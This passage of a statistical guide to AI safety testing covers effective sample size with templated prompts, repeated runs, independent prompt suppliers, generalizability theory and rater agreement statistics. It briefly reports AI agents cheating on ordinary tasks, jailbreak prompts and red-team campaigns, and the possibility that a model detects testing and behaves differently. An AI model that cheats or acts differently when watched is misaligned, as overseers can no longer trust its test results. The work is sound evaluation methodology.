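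Raising this to the power of 60 gives the chance that all 60 templates pass. The upper bound is the value of μ that makes this chance 5%. You can find it by trial and error in a spreadsheet. For the medical prompts, the bound is about 0.7%, the same as about 420 independent prompts would give.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound by the shortcut | Upper bound by the beta-binomial model |
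|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 414 | 0.72% | 0.61% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 316 | 0.94% | 0.71% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 162 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The beta-binomial bound depends on the assumed distribution of failure rates across templates. If most templates never failed and a few failed about 11% of the time, a ρ of 0.1 would give a bound of 0.77% instead of 0.71%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of variants.

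### Estimating ρ from a pilot

The team needs a value for ρ before it can use any of this. If p is the overall harm rate in a pilot, a simple estimate is

ρ = (share of same-template pairs in which both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose the team tries 20 templates with ten variants each on an older chatbot, and 20 of the 200 answers are harmful. Eleven templates have no failures, four have one, two have two, and the other three have three, four and five. Each template has 45 pairs of variants, so there are 900 pairs in all. Both variants fail in 21 of them, or 2.3%. Two unrelated prompts would both fail about 1% of the time. The estimate of ρ is therefore (0.0233 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.15.

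An estimate from 20 templates is rough. Leaving out the one template with five failures would lower it from 0.15 to 0.09, so it seems sensible to calculate the bound for several values of ρ and rely on one of the higher ones.

A pilot with no failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is a problem for safety tests, since a careful bound matters most for chatbots that rarely fail. The team could use the ρ measured on a weaker chatbot, as in the example, or estimate ρ from a graded score, such as severity from 0 to 10, which varies even when no answer is bad enough to count as harmful. Either value may differ from the ρ of the chatbot under test. The cautious alternative is to assume that ρ is 1 and count templates instead of prompts. Sixty templates with no failures give a bound of 4.9%, which holds however similar the variants are, provided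 that the templates are unrelated.

### More templates or more variants

Each extra variant of a template adds less than the one before. If the team wrote 100 variants of each template instead of ten, it would have 6,000 prompts, but at a ρ of 0.1 the effective sample size would rise only from 316 to 550. The effective sample size could never exceed 600, the number of templates divided by ρ. Using 300 templates with two variants each would give an effective sample size of 545 from 600 prompts.

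For a clean result on the 6,000 prompts, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.22%. But if a few templates fail about 10% of the time and the rest never do, the bound is 0.51%. The team can't tell from a clean result which description is right, so it shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

Variants can still show whether a failure depends on a particular medicine or wording, which helps a developer fix it. They are also easier to produce than new templates, because a program can fill the gaps in an existing template, while a new one needs someone to think of another way the chatbot might go wrong.

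### Repeated answers to one prompt

Most chatbots vary their answers to the same prompt, so a model that passes a prompt on one run may fail it on another. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens by giving 876 harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 70,080 answers. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs.

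For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often fewer runs would give the same label as the majority of all 20. One run matched that label for 92.5% of the prompts, three runs for 95.1% and ten runs for 97.8%. These figures combine runs at different temperatures, which few real tests would do. When the temperature was fixed, a single run matched the majority of five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 90.3% at temperature 1.

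Some of the instability came from the judge, which gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts even when Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text five times. Some also came from the three-way labels. Counting partial help as a refusal cut the average share of unstable prompts from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance cut it to 17.8%. Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently. Still, for any system that varies its answers, one answer is likely to be a poor guide to how it handles a particular prompt.

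Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. That is reasonable for labeling individual prompts, but estimating a harm rate doesn't require it. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 5% chance of adding a failure to a single-run test, so its expected contribution to the harm rate is correct. One run per prompt therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, even though it mislabels some prompts.

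The majority label is a much worse basis for a harm rate, because it hides occasional failures. If a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 20 runs of a prompt, the majority label is "harmless". But if 1,000 patients type that prompt, about 50 will get a harmful answer. In the extreme case, the chatbot might fail one time in 20 on each of the 600 medical prompts. The harm rate based on majority labels over 20 runs would then almost certainly be 0%, while a single run of each prompt would produce about 30 harmful answers.

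Occasional failures also matter because a determined user can try again. Larsen estimated that, of the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once, half would produce it within about two attempts on average. Rarer failures take many runs to find. If a prompt fails one time in 20, three runs will miss the failure 86% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes 59 runs.

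The team should keep every result and report the average share of harmful answers per prompt. It can also report the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer at least once, but it should then give the number of runs, because that share tends to rise with more runs.

### When to buy more prompts and when more runs

How to count similar prompts and repeated runs depends on which harm rate the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two measures that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the test questions might have come.

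The same distinction applies to harm. The team might ask how often the chatbot gives harmful answers to these 600 prompts, or how often it does so to all questions of this kind. If none of the 600 answers is harmful, the original bound of 0.5% is correct for these prompts even though they share templates, because each prompt starts a fresh conversation and the only chance involved is in the chatbot's answers. Running every prompt ten times with no harmful answers would lower that bound to 0.05%, but however many runs the team did, it couldn't learn from them how the chatbot would handle a 61st template.

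The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, notes that some models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the results were not enough to show that it would do better on similar questions.

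Extra runs are the better choice when the particular prompts matter in themselves, such as when a developer wants to know whether an update has brought back a known failure, or how often a specific request for a weapon recipe succeeds. For a claim about patients in general, new prompts are usually better. Running 3,000 unrelated prompts once each gives an effective sample size of 3,000. Running 600 unrelated prompts five times each also produces 3,000 answers, but if the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is 1,000. If the correlation is 0.9, the effective sample size is only about 650.

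Cost can change the choice, since a good prompt may need an expert while another run needs only computing time and scoring. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of runs per prompt:

runs per prompt = √[(cost of a new prompt / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If a new prompt costs $20, a run costs 20 cents and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives ten runs per prompt. If ρ is 0.9, it gives about three, because further answers to the same prompt would add little. If a program writes the prompts almost for free, one run per prompt is enough.

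If the prompts also come from templates, the team has to account for similarity between prompts from the same template as well as between answers to the same prompt. When there are plenty of failures, it can handle both by averaging all the answers for each template and calculating the standard error from the 60 averages. This works whatever the correlations are, but like any method based on the standard error, it doesn't work when there are no failures.

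### Mixed models

A mixed model separates the layers instead of averaging over them. For the medical prompts, it would start with the chatbot's overall tendency to give harmful answers, then add an adjustment for each template and another for each prompt. It assumes each set of adjustments follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results. A wide curve for templates means the chatbot is much worse at some kinds of question than at others.

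This can show where more data would help. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Two hazards in a safety dataset could differ in the same way. If 5% of the prompts on overdoses always fail, the team needs more prompts to find out what the failing ones have in common. If every prompt on drug interactions fails one time in 20, a few prompts run many times would reveal nearly as much as many prompts run once.

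NIST found mixed models more efficient than simpler methods, and their estimates of question difficulty can also reveal faulty questions. But mixed models require more assumptions, which are harder to rely on when harms are rare. With no failures, or only two or three, the results contain almost no information about how much the templates differ, so a mixed model improves little on the beta-binomial bound with a cautious ρ.

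### Very small datasets

Some tests have to be small because each case is expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute note in *HiBayES* that a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. HiBayES is their free software for fitting Bayesian mixed models, designed to give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Conventional methods need 20 to 30 in each group.

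HiBayES combines the results with a prior, a statement of which rates seemed plausible before the test. It also uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups, most strongly for groups with little data. If an agent has attempted only five tasks of one type, its results on similar types help to estimate its rate on that type.

In tests by Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall figure midway between the two scores, with a wide interval.

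In a safety test, partial pooling can hide a dangerous result on a single hazard. If the chatbot does well on 11 hazards and badly on questions about pregnancy, a statistical model that assumes all 12 are similar will make the pregnancy result look better than it was. The upper bound on the harm rate can also depend mostly on the prior. After ten clean cases, a prior that treats all harm rates as equally likely gives a bound of about 24%. A prior centred on a harm rate of 1% can give a bound of 2.7%, but that bound was already 3.0% before the test, so the ten cases barely changed it. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating the prior so that others can challenge it. For a small safety test, the team should also publish the bound under a more pessimistic prior.

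One of their rules seems unsafe here. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one chatbot passes all 600 of its independent test cases and another passes all ten of its own. With the flat prior, the intervals for their failure rates are 0% to 0.5% and 0% to 24%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second chatbot could be giving harmful answers to one question in five.

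### Finding the independent unit in published results

Readers of a published harm rate have to work out what the developer or tester counted. In 2023, Anthropic tested its chatbot Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, and Gizmodo reported that it gave a harmful response to four of them. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an upper bound of about 2.8%. The test had at most 328 independent units, one per prompt. If Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, it would have had 1,640 answers but no more independent units. The number of independent units may be lower than 328, because the set included common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and prompts that use the same jailbreak with different requests are related in the same way as variants of a template.

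Tests of AI agents have the same problem, with fewer cases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times.

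For a claim about how agents behave on tasks in general, each scenario counts once, so there are at most 25 independent units. An average cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. An agent that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, by the usual upper bound. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments. If scenarios in the same environment are very similar, the effective number of independent units is closer to 11, and the bound rises to 24%.

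The published intervals are suitably wide. Faisal gives a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate GPT-6.2 Astra from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, but far too few to rank models with rates of 0.8% and 1.1%.

An adaptive red-team campaign, in which an attacker responds to the model's replies, counts as one trial however many messages it contains. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people succeeded, about 133 times each on average. Someone who finds a working method can reuse it, so one person's successes are closely related. There are therefore at most as many independent units as people,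 and if participants share their methods, the whole competition may be a single unit.

Kaur describes a kind of dependence that no choice of unit can fix. A model that can detect that it is being tested might use one strategy throughout, such as refusing anything suspicious. Because every answer would then follow from that strategy, 10,000 clean answers to 10,000 unrelated prompts may be weak evidence of how the model would behave with real users. Estimating ρ from the test would not reveal the problem, because all the answers would be clean.

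## How many independent sources to draw on

The medical team's 60 templates all come from the same few people. If none of them has thought about patients who crush slow-release tablets, no template will cover the danger, and another 60 templates from the same people may well miss it too. Prompts by one author are related much as variants of one template are, but more loosely.

The obvious remedy is to use more sources, but "source" can mean several things.

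| Kind of source | Error that a second one guards against | Example for the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People who write prompts | One author's habits and blind spots | Pharmacists, patients and a security firm each write a third |
| Real user traffic | Prompts unlike anything users type | Questions from a hospital helpline |
| Whole benchmarks | One group's definition of the harm | Another dataset with its own list of dangerous advice |
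| Scoring methods | One judge's strictness or leniency | Two judges with different instructions mark the same answers |
| Software around the model | A result that holds for only one setup | The same model with and without a search tool |

Having many sources of one kind doesn't make up for having only one of another. Ten groups of authors won't help much if the same lenient judge marks all the answers.

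Sources are independent only if they are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose a security firm and a patients' charity both write prompts by filling in the same public list of 60 templates with different medicines. Any danger missing from the list will be missing from both sets of prompts, so the two suppliers count as one source for finding new kinds of failure. The same can happen when two companies use the same language model to write their prompts, or when two benchmarks borrow from the same older one.

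Prompts from a new author can change the result a lot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen prompts for danger, on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points less accurate. The new prompts hid harmful requests in professional language, so they were probably harder as well as unfamiliar, and the gap doesn't show how much each mattered. But testing only on the published prompts would have made Qwen3Guard-8B look far more dependable than it was.

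### How AILuminate chose its suppliers

AILuminate v1.0 is a general safety benchmark from MLCommons, separate from the jailbreak benchmark of the same name. It covers 12 hazards, and outside organisations wrote its prompts. MLCommons' *Prompt Generation Expression of Interest* (2024) invited applications and offered candidates an optional pilot project of about 200 prompts.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons had more than 25 candidates, some from the open call and some from direct contacts, and invited six to submit full proposals and attend an interview. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on organisation and communication, the strength of the proposal, previous work, method and cost, while another member managed the process without scoring. After second interviews, MLCommons chose three core suppliers, a number that came from this selection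 process rather than a statistical calculation.

The three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and two types of user, one who asks directly for something harmful and one who knows a few simple tricks. The benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard, and one set is hidden from developers. Each supplier therefore wrote about 333 prompts per hazard in each set, slightly more than the 299 unrelated prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1% when none of them draws a harmful response.

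The even spread keeps the effect of the supplier separate from the effect of the hazard. If one company had written all the weapons prompts and another all the fraud prompts, a high harm rate on weapons could mean either that the system handled the subject badly or that the first company wrote harder prompts.

MLCommons also required new prompts. Suppliers could write variants of a new prompt if the variants were not essentially the same, but they had to hand over the templates. Testers can use the templates to group related prompts and correct for their similarity.

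The three suppliers were less independent in Hindi because MLCommons let them combine machine translation with human revision. If all three translated English prompts, they could all miss an insult that exists only in Hindi. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture as known limitations of the suppliers' work.

MLCommons therefore commissioned a separate pilot from Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation. According to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), Tattle brought together 23 people who use Hindi every day, including social workers, journalists and psychologists. They wrote 2,000 prompts on hate and sex-related crimes in six 90-minute online workshops. For those hazards, Tattle probably added more independence than a fourth translating company would have.

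### Testing for a supplier effect

A simple check is to leave out one supplier at a time and recalculate the harm rate. Suppose pharmacists, a patients' charity and a security firm each write 200 unrelated prompts for the medical team, covering the same hazards in the same proportions. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 2, 3 and 13 of them respectively, so the overall harm rate is 18 out of 600, or 3%. The rate is 4% without the pharmacists' prompts, 3.75% without the charity's and 1.25% without the security firm's.

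Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the three sets were equally difficult, the chance that any one supplier would account for 13 or more of the 18 failures is about 0.3%. This figure is too low when prompts share templates, because failures then come in groups. In that case, the team can randomly reassign whole templates to suppliers several thousand times and count how often the results are at least as uneven as the real ones.

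The team should read the 13 failures before deciding whether to drop the unusual supplier. The security firm may have found a weakness that the others missed, or it may have written far-fetched prompts. It is usually best to publish each supplier's rate alongside the total. If the team is comparing two chatbots, it should also leave out each supplier in turn and check whether the same chatbot remains safer every time.

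This check cannot detect a supplier effect if the chatbot never fails, and it is unreliable when there are only a few failures. If the chatbot fails only three times, all three failures will come from the same supplier 11% of the time by chance.

### How many suppliers

For a claim about these 600 prompts, the number of suppliers makes no difference. For a claim about what other people might ask, the suppliers are themselves a small sample. The three rates in the example are 1%, 1.5% and 6.5%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for an average of so few values is the average plus or minus

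t × (standard deviation between suppliers) / √(number of suppliers)

where t comes from a standard table and is large when there are few suppliers. For three it is 4.30, which gives a margin of 7.5 points around the measured 3%.

Another way to choose the number is to estimate how likely each supplier is to think of a particular danger. If one in four possible suppliers would think of it, the chance that at least one of k independent suppliers does is 1 − 0.75^k.

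| Independent suppliers | Margin around the average harm rate | Chance of covering a danger that one supplier in four would think of | Chance if one in two would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±27 points | 44% | 75% |
| 3 | ±7.5 points | 58% | 88% |
| 5 | ±3.7 points | 76% | 97% |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | 94% | 99.9% |
| 20 | ±1.4 points | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The margins assume a standard deviation of 3 points and are rough, because a harm rate can't fall below zero. Suppliers that agree more closely would give narrower margins. Three suppliers seem a sensible starting point, because if there are only two and they disagree, nobody can tell which is unusual. Going from three to five halves the margin, and each supplier after that narrows it by less.

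### Changing the prompts and changing the scorer

Whole benchmarks differ in both their prompts and their scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two by combining each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers, which gave 25 tests for each of 13 models. Four were standard chatbots, three were versions altered to stop them refusing requests, and six were versions that other developers had trained further, some for subjects such as finance or medicine.

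When Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the prompts the same and changed the scorer, a model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. When they kept the scorer and changed the prompts, it was 9.9 points. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and at least that many would occur by chance 29% of the time if the two mattered equally. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gives 5%. The evidence that scoring matters more than prompts is therefore fairly weak, but both clearly matter a lot.

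Some scorers varied much more across prompt sets than others. JailbreakBench's, which requires specific harmful details, varied least, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. Scorers disagreed most on the prompts from HarmEval, whose makers had selected them for toxic language. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that such prompts often lead to borderline answers, which scorers with different thresholds rate differently.

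The choice of benchmark hardly affected which models ranked best and worst. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were unstable, and one finance model moved across nine places depending on the combination of benchmarks. One benchmark may be enough to identify a very unsafe model, but someone choosing between two middling models needs several.

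Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. All five benchmarks' categories came from AI companies' usage policies, but their definitions of "privacy" seem to have differed. Averaging their privacy scores would mix several definitions, so it is better to report them separately.

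Even a single scorer's results can vary as if they came from several sources. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to the same judge model changed the harm rate for one category of the HarmBench benchmark by up to 39.6 points.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for working out which kind of source to add. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), Kishore applied it to language models that rated how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Repeated ratings from one model with one set of instructions had an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient was only 0.74 when Kishore treated the choice of model and instructions as possible sources of error. Adding models and instructions raised the coefficient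 most, and repeating the same ratings raised it least.

For a safety test that compares several chatbots using prompts from several suppliers, the coefficient is

G = V(chatbot) / [V(chatbot) + V(chatbot × supplier)/k + V(rest)/n]

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. V(chatbot) is the variance of the chatbots' true average harm rates. V(chatbot × supplier) measures how much a chatbot's harm rate on one supplier's prompts differs from the rate expected from its average and the supplier's general difficulty. V(rest) is the remaining variation from prompt to prompt. The number of suppliers is k, and the total number of prompts is n. G runs from 0, where the measured ranking is pure noise, to 1, where a new set of suppliers and prompts would give the same ranking.

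Suppose the chatbots have harm rates of around 3%, V(chatbot) is 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), V(chatbot × supplier) is 6 and V(rest) is 300. With three suppliers and 600 prompts, G is 4 / (4 + 2 + 0.5), or 0.62. Ten times as many prompts from the same suppliers would raise G only to 0.66, and no number of prompts from them could raise it above 0.67. Ten suppliers writing 60 prompts each would raise G to 0.78 with the same total number of prompts.

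Tests for rare harms need many prompts as well as many sources. If the harm rates are around 0.75% and their standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points, G can't exceed about 0.42 with 600 prompts, however many suppliers there are.

G is also the wrong measure for showing that one chatbot's harm rate is below a limit. If one supplier's prompts are harder for every chatbot, the ranking and G stay the same, but every measured harm rate goes up. G will also be close to zero if all the chatbots are equally safe, even on an excellent test, because there are no real differences to find.

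### Can one score sum up a model's safety?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. Six leading models answered the questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work), giving 60,112 scored answers. The generalizability analysis used the five models with complete results and treated both benchmarks and scaffolds as sources.

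The coefficient for a single combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. It was low mainly because models did well on one benchmark and badly on another, which accounted for 58.8% of the variance. Gringras projected that 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51. If adding benchmarks keeps reducing the error at the same rate, reaching 0.8 would take nearly 50 benchmarks.

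These results are a good reason not to base a deployment decision on one combined score, but they don't show that such scores are worthless. With only five models, the interval covers almost the whole range from useless to very good. The estimate is also fragile, since it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and was 0.00 before Gringras removed faulty records. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the finding as "near-zero" generalizability, which is a stronger claim than the October 2026 version of the study supports.

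Individual benchmarks can be good even when the coefficient is low. A model can be free of social bias and still flatter its users, so tests of the two shouldn't be expected to rank models in the same order. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting each kind of harm separately.

The scaffold had little effect on average, explaining 0.5% of the variation in answers compared with 15.1% for the benchmark, but it had large effects on particular models. One scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer that plans to use a scaffold therefore has to test the model inside it.

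### Why more tasks may not help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar ceiling in tests of what AI agents can do. They analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. On the nine benchmarks of one large leaderboard, the coefficient for ranking the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the coefficient would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

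The main problem there was that most of these benchmarks had used only two scaffolds, and some models worked much better with one than with the other. More tasks would measure that advantage more precisely but would not show whether it would last under a third scaffold.

The same data were much better for ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. A hospital that will use one chatbot exactly as its developer supplies it therefore doesn't need to test other scaffolds, but a researcher who wants to say that one underlying model is safer than another does need to test them.

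Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for ranking models across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark that best distinguished the models, increased the uncertainty more than leaving out any other.

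These were tests of ability, which agents often fail. When failures are rare, noise from individual prompts makes up more of the error, so a safety team should estimate the variances from its own pilot before cutting prompts to add more sources.

### Test prompts and real questions

Even among ten independent suppliers, there may be no patient with a real problem. Prompts from real conversations would fix this, but they are hard to get. Ghosh and colleagues say that using them in AILuminate would have been almost impossible because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts.

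Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first by comparing words and then by using a neural network to compare meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Between benchmark prompts and user queries, it was only 0.057 and 0.055.

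Kaur also argues that AdvBench and HarmBench partly duplicate each other, which would make them count as fewer than two independent sources. The reported distances support this only weakly, because the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Checking the two sets for shared or reworded requests would test the claim more directly.

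An obvious objection to the main finding is that these benchmarks are not meant to resemble ordinary use. They contain harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, that most people never make. The questions in any dataset on one subject, even a fully realistic set about medicines, would also resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Measuring how closely the two benchmarks resemble real attacks would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

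What the medical team should compare its prompts with depends on the claim it wants to make. To say how often ordinary patients get dangerous advice, it should compare them with patients' questions, perhaps from a helpline that has permission to share them. Those questions are a poor standard for judging how well the chatbot resists people seeking a lethal dose. For that claim, the team needs prompts from people who know how such users disguise their requests. A team making both claims should build a set for each and report their harm rates separately.

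## How many human raters to use and how far they must agree

A pharmacist and a nurse might read the same answer about a double dose and disagree on whether it is dangerous. The harm rates in the examples so far were calculated as if such judgements were settled. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on how consistently AI evaluations measure things, points out that adding test items does not help if the problem is disagreement between raters.

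### From a written rule to a final label

The medical team starts with its rule about serious risk of injury, then adds examples on both sides of the line and instructions for awkward cases, such as an answer that gives a wrong dose but tells the patient to check with a pharmacist. The raters practise on answers that won't count, and the team rewrites any part of the rule that the raters interpret differently. Each rater then labels the real answers alone. The team calculates how far the raters agree before they discuss their disputes or pass them to a third person.

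If the team calculated agreement after the discussion, the result would mostly reflect how persuasive the raters are. A senior doctor could persuade a junior colleague to change every answer they disagreed on, and their agreement would then be 100%.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts judged the same outputs from eight models. They saw the user's instruction, the screen and the safety policy, but not the model's name, the reference answer, the automated score or each other's judgement. They could flag an output as uncertain. The researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes.

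Hiding this information matters because a shared hint can make raters agree for the wrong reason. For *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety benchmark (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers checked a sample of 500 prompts. The raters decided for themselves whether each prompt was harmful, but for the type of harm they both saw the same proposed category and only confirmed or rejected it. They made the same decision 94.2% of the time. They would probably have agreed less often if each had chosen from a list of eleven categories.

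### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who each marked 3% of answers as harmful at random would agree on about 94% of them all.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater marks a share a of the answers as harmful and the other marks a share b, p_e is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

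Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For two raters and two labels, D_o is the share of answers on which they disagree. D_e is the share on which they would disagree if someone shuffled all the labels at random. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of how well models remove private information, gives it as

D_e = 2n₀n₁ / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the total number of labels, n₁ the number of "harmful" labels and n₀ the number of "harmless" ones. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing labels and with severity scales. With two raters who mark similar shares of answers as harmful, alpha and kappa are almost equal.

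### Why 95% agreement can be excellent or poor

Suppose two raters label 1,000 answers from a very unsafe chatbot and 1,000 from a much safer one.

| Answers | Both say harmful | Only the first does | Only the second does | Both say harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe chatbot | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Safer chatbot | 5 | 25 | 25 | 945 |

The raters agree on 950 answers in each case. For the unsafe chatbot, each rater marks half the answers as harmful, so p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.90. For the safer chatbot, each rater marks 3% as harmful, so p_e is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.9418) / 0.0582, or about 0.14. Alpha is also 0.90 for the unsafe chatbot and 0.14 for the safer one.

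Kappa can also be low for real labels when raters agree on most items. When Abdelnasser and colleagues asked two raters which variety of Arabic each of 1,440 answers was in, the raters agreed 98.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.419. Nearly all the answers were in Modern Standard Arabic. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two sets of scores for the form of a summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, kappa was 0 for some labels because one rater had given every item the same label.

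The low kappa is only partly a quirk of the formula, though researchers often treat it as one and call it the kappa paradox. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their kappa is 0.78 if half the answers are harmful, 0.51 if 3% are, and 0.27 if 1% are.

The raters are equally skilled in all three cases, but their labels become less useful as harm becomes rarer. When 1% of answers are harmful, each rater flags 2.9% of them, and more than two-thirds of those flags are false alarms. A team relying on either rater would report almost three times the true harm rate. The two raters would still agree on 96% of the answers, so percent agreement would not reveal this error.

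### What to report when harm is rare

Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters mark as harmful. When q is 3%, chance agreement is about 6% under AC1 and 94% under kappa.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that AC1 can be positive even when raters label at random. The safer chatbot's AC1 is 0.95, but two raters labeling at random at a 3% rate would get about 0.94.

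| Labels | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on harmful answers | Agreement on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe chatbot | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |
| Safer chatbot | 95% | 0.14 | 0.95 | 17% | 97% |
| Random labels, 3% harmful | 94% | 0 | 0.94 | 3% | 97% |

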